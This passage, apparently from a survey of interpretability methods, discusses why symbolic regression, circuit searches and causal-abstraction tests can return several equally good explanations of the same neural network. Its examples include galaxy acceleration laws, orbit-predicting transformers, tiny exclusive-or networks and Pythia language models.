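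A second test used a constant, y = 31, plus noise. PySR failed in all 12 combinations of noise and sample size. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo trace this largely to PySR's selection rule. The rule gives no score to the shortest expression on the frontier, so it can never select a constant, though a user who inspected the whole frontier could still choose the constant.

### A law of galaxies that the data cannot pick out

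Astronomers face the same problem with rotating galaxies. They can calculate the acceleration g_bar that Newton's law predicts from the visible stars and gas, and the actual acceleration g_obs from the speed of rotation. At low accelerations, g_obs is much larger than g_bar. The usual explanation is dark matter. Under a competing theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), the law changes so that g_obs equals g_bar at high accelerations and is proportional to √g_bar at very low ones. The formula that connects the two quantities, called the radial acceleration relation, is therefore part of the dispute.

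In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023) looked for this formula in 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. They used exhaustive symbolic regression, which generates and scores every formula up to a given length. A limit of nine nodes gave about 22.4 million formulas. This search cannot miss a good short formula, so if it returns the wrong one, the cause is the data or the scoring.

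The best formula beat the standard MOND formulas by more than 55 nats. To find out whether this counted against MOND, Desmond and colleagues generated artificial data from a known MOND law:

g_obs = g_bar / (1 − exp(−√(g_bar/g₀)))

They kept the real values of g_bar and the real error sizes, set g₀ to 1.127 (all accelerations here are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s²), and combined ten such datasets to reduce the effect of chance. The search found fifteen formulas with shorter description lengths than the true law. The table compares the best of them with the true law, where x stands for g_bar and the results are scaled to a single dataset. The totals are negative because the length needed to state continuous data depends on an arbitrary unit, and only the differences between totals matter.

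| Formula | Errors | Form | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x | −2045.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | −2027.4 |
| True law | −2041.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −2021.1 |

The description length of the form is the number of nodes times the logarithm of the number of distinct symbols, which gives 8 × ln 5 = 12.9 nats for the rival and 9 × ln 6 = 16.1 for the law. The rival needs 3.2 fewer nats for the form and 4.1 fewer for the errors, but 1.0 more for the constants. Its total is therefore 6.3 nats shorter, which makes it more than 500 times as probable as the law that generated the data.

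Here the true law also fits slightly worse, whereas in the comparison with a constant its only disadvantage was that it took longer to state. Desmond and colleagues point out that more measurements of the same kind would therefore not make it rank first. One possible reason is that both g_bar and g_obs contain errors, which the formula used to measure fit handles only approximately. They found that this approximation slightly biases the fitted constants. If it also favours some wrong formulas, enough data is no longer guaranteed to reveal the true one.

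Measurements over a wider range would help distinguish the law from its rival. At the lowest measured acceleration, 0.0083, the law gives 0.101 and the rival gives 0.105. They differ more at 0.0001, where the law gives 0.011 and the rival gives 0.019, because the rival levels off at 0.0091 while the law continues towards zero. The data don't include the inputs that would best test MOND's prediction for low accelerations. Only two of the ten best formulas for the artificial data had the true law's square-root behaviour in that range.

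A second set of artificial data was generated from a longer MOND law, which includes the pull of surrounding galaxies. This law has 59 nodes in this language, or 45 if the language includes tanh as a basic symbol. It fitted its own data almost as well as the best short formula did, but encoding its form alone took 139.9 nats, which made its total description about 130 nats longer. Preferring short descriptions can therefore mean rejecting a true law by a wide margin when that law is long.

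Desmond and colleagues conclude that the galaxy data can neither confirm nor refute MOND. The best formula for the real data had a probability of 93%, but only among formulas with at most nine nodes, and description lengths were still falling at that limit. The researchers attribute a sharp kink in the formula to this limit. Desmond reports a similar result for the Friedmann equation, the standard law for the expansion of the universe. Simpler formulas scored better than it by 7.12 nats on one dataset and by 4.91 on another, but they behave almost identically over the observed range, so he does not count this as evidence against the equation.

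### Misfit in place of noise

A search can miss the true formula even when no noise hides it. Data from a network component contain no measurement noise, because the same input always gives the same output, and researchers can query the component as often as they like. Desmond describes a test in which six programs received 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve of the normal distribution. Exhaustive search recovered the formula in its simplest form, and Operon found a longer version of it. The other four, including PySR, returned only approximations.

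A more serious problem is that a short program usually leaves out part of what a component does. For example, the Python programs written to explain attention heads only partly match the heads' attention. The difference between a component's output and the program's is the misfit.

Misfit and noise both enter the description length through E, the mean squared error. Reuter and de Franca note that the observed error does not clearly distinguish an inadequate model from measurement noise. For example, every formula fitted the artificial data much better than the real galaxy data, and Desmond and colleagues could not tell whether real galaxies follow no simple formula or whether their artificial noise was too simple.

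The threshold calculation therefore also applies to small samples, as long as the misfit is unrelated to the program's output. With 100 inputs, D = 5 and k = 3, a program that explains less than about a sixth of a component's variance has a longer description than a constant, even if it correctly describes one part of what the component does.

The idea of a Rashomon set also applies to programs that explain neural network components. Suppose two programs each leave 10% of a component's variance unexplained. If their errors are unrelated, the mean squared difference between the programs is 20% of that variance, and if their errors are exactly opposite, it is 40%. Two programs that each explain 90% of the variance can therefore differ more from each other than either differs from the component.

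More data does not help with misfit in the same way as it does with random noise. Random noise has no pattern that a formula could describe, so with enough data, extra terms no longer shorten the total description, and the true formula gives the shortest one. Misfit does have a pattern, because the network computed it, so more data can justify extra terms. Suppose an extra term takes 15 nats to state and reduces the mean squared error by 1%. With N inputs, it shortens the description of the errors by about N/200 nats, which exceeds 15 nats after about 3,000 inputs. With a million inputs, a reduction of 0.003% is enough.

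As queries accumulate, minimising description length selects longer and longer programs, until one reproduces the component exactly. A similar effect may explain the sine in the formula that Tan and colleagues found for a language model's multiplication. Anyone who wants a short program has to decide how much error to accept, even with unlimited data.

The unlearnable phase does not apply to network components either. Noise destroys information, but running a component on a single input where two programs disagree shows its exact output. That output may match neither program. If one program predicts 0.7, the other predicts 0.5 and the component outputs 0.6, the result rules out both as exact descriptions and gives no reason to prefer either as an approximation.

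The best approximation then depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a component computes x² and the hypothesis language contains only straight lines. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, which explains 94% of the variance. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is 3x − 13/6. More queries within either range will not bring the two lines closer. If the data came from a straight line plus noise, both ranges would give the same line with enough queries.

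Misfit is easier to investigate than noise because it can be reproduced. A researcher can find the inputs where a program's error is largest, query the component on similar inputs, and look for the rule the program is missing.

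## Laws of gravity fitted to a transformer that predicts orbits

Newton's law of gravitation is a convenient test for symbolic explanations of neural networks because the correct formula is known. The force between a planet and a star is F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits and then used symbolic regression to see whether it had learned this law.

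The transformer learned from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, represented as sequences of positions. Each coordinate had 7,000 intervals with a token for each, so the transformer could predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. The trained network predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

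Predicting orbits this accurately doesn't require Newton's law. Kepler predicted the positions of planets from the ellipses they trace, decades before Newton explained the ellipses by a force. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a test called the inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 small datasets, each with a different target calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. Then they checked whether it generalised like a predictor that works directly from those quantities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits where those quantities were very different, and different predictions for orbits where they were similar.

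### Five samples, five formulas

To find out what the network was doing instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They drew 1,000 points at random from a test set and had PySR look for a formula that gives the network's predictions in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. The formula could have up to 20 nodes and could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, which is more than enough for Newton's law. They did this five times with different random points:

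| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | apart from the sine, grows with distance |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | almost constant |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | oscillates rapidly with the planet's mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | often negative, which the size of a force cannot be |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | depends only on the star's mass |

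The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so cos(2.19m₁) is always very close to 1 and the second formula is almost constant. In a further experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which decreases with distance but much too fast. Between r = 10 and r = 20 it falls by a factor of about 22,000, whereas under Newton's law the force falls by a factor of 4.

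All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, which received no information about which sample a point would end up in. The network therefore computed one function throughout, and the formulas differ because of the choice of points and the randomness of the search. So Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample" cannot be literally true.

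### What the control rules out

There are three possible reasons why such small changes had such a large effect:

- **No compact law:** no short formula describes the network's force predictions well.
- **Search failure:** a good short formula exists, but PySR didn't find it.
- **Uninformative data:** several formulas fit the sampled points equally well, as with the single soliton.

In a control that helps decide between them, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It based its prediction for each test point on the forces at the two most similar training points. With the same points and settings, PySR then found Newton's law in all five samples.

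The control shows that PySR can find Newton's law with these settings, and that the points are varied enough to distinguish it from other formulas. If the fine-tuned transformer had computed Newton's law accurately, the search would almost certainly have found it.

It doesn't rule them out for everything else the transformer might have computed. The simple predictor's forces were close to the true ones, but the transformer's were not. As the threshold calculation for noisy data showed, a large misfit can keep the search from finding a formula in a small sample, so the transformer could have computed a rough version of Newton's law that the search missed. The almost constant formula in the second sample would be consistent with this, since PySR's "score" rule can never select a plain constant. One could test this explanation by adding errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces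 and running the search again.

The search was also limited to formulas in m₁, m₂ and r. The transformer received a series of positions but not the masses, so its predictions might follow a short formula in other quantities, such as the orbit's dimensions. The control therefore supports "no compact law" only for formulas in m₁, m₂ and r.

### A network with forces built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already obtained Newton's formula from a neural network. They used 30 years of trajectories for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their model was a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as an edge. A small neural network, the edge function, calculated a vector for each pair. The model added up the vectors for each body and divided the sum by an adjustable number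 to get the body's acceleration.

This design makes the vectors act as forces and the adjustable numbers as masses, so PySR only had to find a formula for one component, the edge function. Using 500 points and only the four arithmetic operations, PySR gave its highest score to a formula with the form of Newton's law. Tan and colleagues have since automated this procedure of fitting formulas to network components in SymTorch.

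Lemos and colleagues stress that this was possible only because they had built in a good deal of physics:

- **Newton's second law:** acceleration is force divided by mass.
- **Newton's third law:** two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other.
- **Spherical symmetry:** no direction in space is special. They encouraged the network to learn this by rotating the data randomly during training.
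- **Choice of coordinates:** the network received the positions of bodies relative to each other, in spherical coordinates and with distances on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale the inverse-square law is a straight line, log F = log(G·m₁m₂) − 2 log r.

The orbits alone still did not fully determine the masses or the formula. Doubling every mass and every force leaves all the accelerations unchanged, so the sun's mass had to be fixed at 1. The paper calls the masses of bodies that hardly affect any others "unidentifiable". The search also returned a longer formula that predicted the same orbits as the Newtonian one, and the paper does not claim that PySR finds a unique equation.

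The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. It leaves out the network's errors, so it describes the solar system better than it describes the network. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that interpretability research explains the model and not the world.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

A transformer may need much less built-in physics than this. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed star. They used continuous coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network receives as input.

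Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If x(t) is the planet's position and Δt is a short time step, then

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − (GM/r³)·x(t)·Δt²

Here M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. In Liu and colleagues' units, where GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 per step.

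Given more positions, a network can use Kepler's method instead. With the star at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies r + ax + by = p, where r is the point's distance from the star and a, b and p are constants. Three positions determine these constants, and the network can then continue the curve without calculating a force.

To see which method the networks used, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes, which try to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes:

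| Context length | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a short context leads to a Newtonian network and a long context leads to a Keplerian network. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one.

If this is right, the two methods are rival explanations that make the same predictions for undisturbed orbits, like the two programs that compute AND of three bits in different orders. But a linear probe shows only that a quantity can be read off from a network, not that the network uses it, and both quantities could be read off fairly well from both networks. Intervening on the networks' internal values would give stronger evidence. Another test would be to give the planet a sudden push. Newton's method needs only two positions after the push, while Kepler's would fit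 one ellipse to positions from two different orbits. The training data included no such pushes, though, so the networks' predictions might match neither method.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained had access to long stretches of each orbit, so it may have relied on ellipses. That would explain why a search limited to masses and distance found no sensible law. Liu and colleagues also found a more basic problem in the released version. Each of the 7,000 intervals had its own vector, which started out random, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Unless the network stores positions in some nonlinear way, this is too imprecise to calculate the squared distance r² accurately.

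### What fine-tuning changes

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the problem was fine-tuning, which changes a network's weights, so the formulas describe the changed network rather than the one that learned to predict orbits. When they repeated the experiment, a linear probe on the original network predicted forces that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached 0.45, so the original network had made the force easier to extract with a linear probe.

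Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a supernova simulation, the original network predicted poorly, and a linear probe for energy had a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the original network from the five formulas. The evidence that the original network contains Newton's law is weaker. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues describe as only partly capturing the force. Internò and colleagues also ran PySR on the output of their probe, and they list three formulas of increasing length:

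- 1/(1/r + 1.16)
- sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))
- 0.1/r² plus a sine term

They interpret the last formula as recovering the inverse-square law. But in the first, gravity increases with distance, and none of the three includes the planet's mass. The formulas for the original network are therefore also unstable.

They also object that the fine-tuning data contained only stars with the mass of the sun. That objection seems to apply to a separate experiment on our own solar system. For the five formulas, Vafa and colleagues used simulated stars with 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass.

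### Stability as a test

Running a search several times and comparing the results is an easy test that researchers also use on ordinary scientific data. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) ran PySR 25 times and, among equally good formulas, preferred those that recurred most consistently. *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025) applied the test to many random resamples of each of two real datasets. In the atmospheric data, no term appeared in more than 11% of the resulting equations, so the paper treats that case as unresolved. In the sea surface temperature data, the same three terms appeared every time.

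Formulas that look different can make similar predictions. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) ran its method 25 times on simulated lung cancer treatment, where the true equations are known. The most frequent terms were all correct, and the runs differed mainly in how they approximated one growth curve. Comparing formulas by their predictions is therefore better than comparing them by their form. The five formulas for the orbit transformer also differ in their predictions. If a planet moves twice as far from its star, three of them predict no change in the force, while the other two generally predict a change.

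A stable formula can still be wrong or useless. *Learning effective Sargassum transport dynamics from limited drifter observations* (2026), which models how floating seaweed drifts, found that some equations kept the same terms across resamples but hardly improved predictions for new trajectories. The single soliton is a clearer example because every resample would lead to the same wrong law.

Resampling cannot expose a coincidence that holds throughout the dataset, so checking for one requires data from different conditions. The five samples of orbits all came from one test set. Even if they had all led to the same formula, that formula might have failed for other kinds of solar system.

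## All the explanations of a small exclusive-or network

The five formulas for the orbit transformer were a sample of those that would have fitted its predictions about equally well. A complete list is possible only for very small networks, so Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute exclusive-or and other logic gates, and tested every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes exclusive-or perfectly. Some researchers would explain such a network by finding a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then working out what the units in that circuit compute. Others would start from an algorithm and look for the place where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, using four searches:

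| What they searched for | Requirement | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | gives the right outputs when run alone | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | one logic gate per neuron, consistent with its activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms | formulas for exclusive-or built from AND, OR and NOT, up to depth 3 | 56 |
| Mappings of algorithms onto neurons | every interchange intervention comes out as predicted | 159, for only two algorithms |

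The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest. The researchers searched for circuits by running each resulting subnetwork by itself on the test inputs. To interpret a perfect circuit, they looked, layer by layer, for thresholds that turn each neuron's activation into the 0 or 1 of a logic gate. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total.

The mapping search tried assigning an algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons and tested each assignment with interchange interventions. Both algorithms tried on this network passed. The count of 159 includes only "minimal" mappings, so nested versions of one mapping don't inflate it.

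### Two readings of the same neurons

The paper's appendix describes a second exclusive-or network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of its twelve sparsest circuits has 24 interpretations, and two of these disagree about a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, which we can call n₀ and n₁. The thresholds in the two interpretations imply that the activations fall into three levels:

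| Input bits equal to 1 | Activation of n₀ | Activation of n₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| One | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

A logic gate has only two values, so any interpretation has to merge two of the three levels. Merging the upper two gives NAND, which is 0 only when both bits are 1. Merging the lower two gives NOR, which is 1 only when both bits are 0. The two interpretations merge different levels:

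- **Explanation X:** n₀ computes NAND and n₁ computes NOR. A neuron in the next layer computes "if n₀, then n₁", and the output negates it.
- **Explanation Y:** n₀ computes NOR and n₁ computes NAND. The neuron in the next layer computes "if n₁, then n₀", and the output negates it.

X and Y are both correct on all four inputs. With one bit equal to 1, for example, NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so "if NAND, then NOR" is false and the output is 1. X and Y contain the same formula but put its parts in different places, so they conflict under the definition that Méloux and colleagues use. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit the neuron that computes NOR, though not to someone who only wants to predict the output.

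A more natural description might be that both neurons count the ones in the input. The search could not return this description because its hypothesis language contained only two-valued features.

One intervention that can distinguish X from Y copies n₀ from a run on the source input (0, 0) into a run on the base input (0, 1). Under X, n₀ computes NAND, which is 1 for both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. Under Y, n₀ computes NOR, which is 0 for the base input and 1 for the source input. The copy therefore makes "if n₁, then n₀" true, and the output should drop to 0.

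Unlike the search for interpretations, the search for mappings used such swaps. On this second network, 4 of the 56 formulas passed, with 12 mappings in total. If the paper's two lists number the neurons in the same way, Y is among the 12 and X is not, so interventions eliminated one of these rivals.

The 12 mappings also include some duplicates. Two of the four formulas are

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

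Here ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. By De Morgan's laws, these formulas differ only in which value of an intermediate gate is labelled 1. The other two formulas form a similar pair, with an extra step that does not affect the result. Declaring such relabelling irrelevant in advance leaves two algorithms and six mappings, far fewer than 114,230 but still more than one. For instance, the NOR in explanation Y could be in n₀ or in the third neuron of the same layer.

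*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) make this point about location more generally.

### Why the sparsest circuit does not settle it

Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts would not decide between X and Y, which use the same circuit and the same number of gates. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more unit. The shorter candidate can be the wrong one, as in the single-soliton example.

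They suggest a stricter test instead, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states, and a researcher who leaves out a component must show by intervention that it makes no difference. Many of the 85 circuits might fail this test, since running a circuit alone shows that it can compute exclusive-or, not that the full network relies on it.

### Wider networks and more tasks

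Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks, with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the width grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the searches found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

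The circuit figures are lower bounds. A network with five units per hidden layer has 40 connections and so about a trillion possible subnetworks, too many to test. The search therefore covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. The larger circuits it skipped would probably have added the most interpretations, because the number of interpretations grows exponentially with a circuit's size. The search also assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed gates spread over several neurons. This limit also applies to the 45,543 interpretations of the first network.

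Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the network learned up to four gates at once, and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected this, because a network that learns more tasks has fewer units available for each one. Large language models have many more units than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so we cannot predict from these two trends how many explanations they would have.

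Changing the training process did not remove the ambiguity either. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

### Do toy networks prove anything?

A network with nine units is enough to refute the claim that the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation. Such a guarantee would have to hold in small networks too, so one counterexample disproves it. The counterexample doesn't show how often rival explanations occur in larger networks, such as language models.

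Méloux and colleagues took a small step in that direction by training a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 units, three layers of three units, and one output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, feeding it the activations that real images produce, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can be joined to each of these, so if the earlier part has at least one, the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that the ambiguity also arises with real data. But the part they searched was tiny, so we learn little from the experiment about the effect of size.

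*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), a later study by three of the same researchers, examined the language models GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit searches in such models usually score each connection by replacing the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt and measuring the change in the output. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that matter most. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so most searches approximate them.

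The researchers resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The index was about 0.8 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

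Changing the search settings sometimes had a much larger effect. One task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits share only three connections. Yet they were about equally accurate, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of the prompts.

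These circuits count as rivals by the field's usual measure. But they are weaker evidence than the perfect circuits of the toy networks, because more circuits qualify when the criterion allows errors on a fifth of the prompts. On the other two tasks, the circuits for this model were wrong on more than two thirds of the prompts, so their disagreements provide little evidence about how the model works.

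The researchers point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Some of it may come from small samples or from the approximations, which better methods could reduce. But the approximations are not the only cause. When the researchers calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

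The study that found more alternative neuron circuits when a model was less confident also suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks. But nobody has enumerated the circuits of a language model, so the number of alternatives there is unknown.

### Any algorithm in any network

Interchange interventions eliminated explanation X, and 52 of the 56 formulas, because the researchers had to assign each gate to actual neurons. The test becomes weaker if experimenters can also look for variables in other coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues needed a rotation to find the two inputs of their AND network. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter makes the swap there, and the inverse of the map converts the result back into activations. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, allows the map to be any reversible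 function, including a nonlinear one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** one could number all possible inputs, as is the case for texts and digital images.
- **No collisions:** different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
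- **Reachable outputs:** in every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- **Enough room:** the network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, randomly initialised transformers almost surely have no collisions. They also found none among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network.

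The proof is easier to follow with an example, the component that computes the AND of three bits, and its rival programs P (which starts with a AND b) and Q (which starts with b AND c). Reading each input's bits as a binary number gives the eight inputs the numbers 0 to 7, so (0, 1, 1) is input 3 and (1, 1, 0) is input 6.

1. Since different inputs produce different activations, a map can give the activations for input 3 the coordinates (3, 3), those for input 6 the coordinates (6, 6), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so either one contains enough information to work out any intermediate value. We declare the first coordinate to be the intermediate value of the program we want to test.
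2. Now take input 3 as the base and input 6 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (6, 3). No real input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they stand for.
3. Program P predicts an output of 1 after this swap, and program Q predicts 0. To make P pass, we let (6, 3) stand for activations that lead to an output of 1. To make Q pass, we choose activations that lead to 0.
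4. We do the same for every other mixed pair. Activations are real numbers, so there are always enough unused ones to keep the map reversible.

Both programs now score perfectly on the same component. The network computes only the last step, from the chosen activations to the output, and the rest is a table of correct answers stored in the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't show that training would find one. To see what happens in practice, they trained flexible maps made of reversible neural networks and tested them on swaps not used in training.

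One of these experiments had a known right answer. The task combines three conditions, and two algorithms solve it:

(a AND b) OR (b AND c)
b AND (a OR c)

The researchers trained a network to carry out the first algorithm, with its intermediate values in the second layer. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy in that layer was perfect for the first algorithm and about 0.75 for the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. They then trained a network to use the second algorithm, and nonlinear maps gave perfect scores for both algorithms. So with nonlinear maps, the test could no longer identify which algorithm the researchers had trained the network to use.

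On another task, however, no learned map reached much more than 50% for an algorithm that stores a complete copy of one of its inputs. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly, but not the full training set. The theorem's all-purpose map can therefore be too complicated to learn.

### Perfect scores for untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map. Bob gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm returns the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

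With nonlinear maps, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy before any training. These models cannot do the task, so they cannot be using this algorithm to solve it. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. The alignment worked here even though the theorem's fifth assumption did not hold.

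In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the researchers tested with new names, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. The fully trained model still had a perfect score with a nonlinear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. This suggests that the maps for the random model relied on particular names, while those for the trained model used something more general. Testing on inputs that differ systematically from the training data therefore restores some of the test's value, though it does not guarantee a unique algorithm.

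### Restricting the maps

The standard reply is to limit the maps, usually to linear functions or rotations. A linear map is too simple to store a separate answer for every possible swap, so a high score is harder to get by accident. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

The restriction assumes, however, that networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features in question are stored this way. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. An experiment that allows only linear maps also can't show that the information is stored linearly, since that is one of its assumptions.

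So far, the assumption seems to have caused few problems in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that causal variables with nonlinear representations had been found in small recurrent networks, but not yet in a pretrained large language model. But most searches have used linear maps, which would have missed such variables.

A more serious difficulty is that linear maps can make an algorithm seem to explain a network when it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output.

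Suppose this neuron has the value −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Suppose also that another coordinate is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and that the model chooses "are" when this second coordinate is positive. The pair of values is (−1, −0.5) for "the man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman next to the counter". The model continues both with "is".

If we now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, one of the new axes runs diagonally between gender and number. Copying the value on this axis from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds 1 to both of the original coordinates. The pair becomes (0, 0.5), and the model chooses "are". The swap used the gender neuron to push the model along a direction that it normally uses for number, so the subject's gender only appears to have determined the verb.

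Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they also found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching the network's behaviour under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

Tighter restrictions do not guarantee uniqueness either, since two algorithms passed on the exclusive-or network without any rotation.

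Two controls would make a high score more informative. The first fits the same kind of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network, and the second fits it to an algorithm the network clearly does not use, such as one in which gender determines the verb. If either control scores as high as the proposed explanation, the score is not evidence for that explanation.

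## Competing explanations of networks that multiply permutations

In 2023, two groups of researchers analyzed the same kind of small neural network and disagreed about how it works. A year later, a third group found both explanations incomplete and combined them. People wrote all three explanations, but they had the same difficulty as the automated searches, because much of their evidence also fitted a rival explanation.

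The networks learned to multiply permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and three objects have six of them: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Each list gives the places to which the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 move, so 231 moves the first object to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1. The product xy is the result of carrying out y first and then x. If x = 213 and y = 132, the first object stays in place 1 and then moves to 2, the second moves to 3 and stays there, and the third moves to 2 and then to 1. So xy is 231, while yx is 312.

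The researchers mostly used five objects, which have 120 permutations and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives x and y and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers z. It has one hidden layer, usually with 128 units, and apart from a constant for each answer its scores are

score(z) = Σ_i u_i(z) · max(0, l_i(x) + r_i(y))

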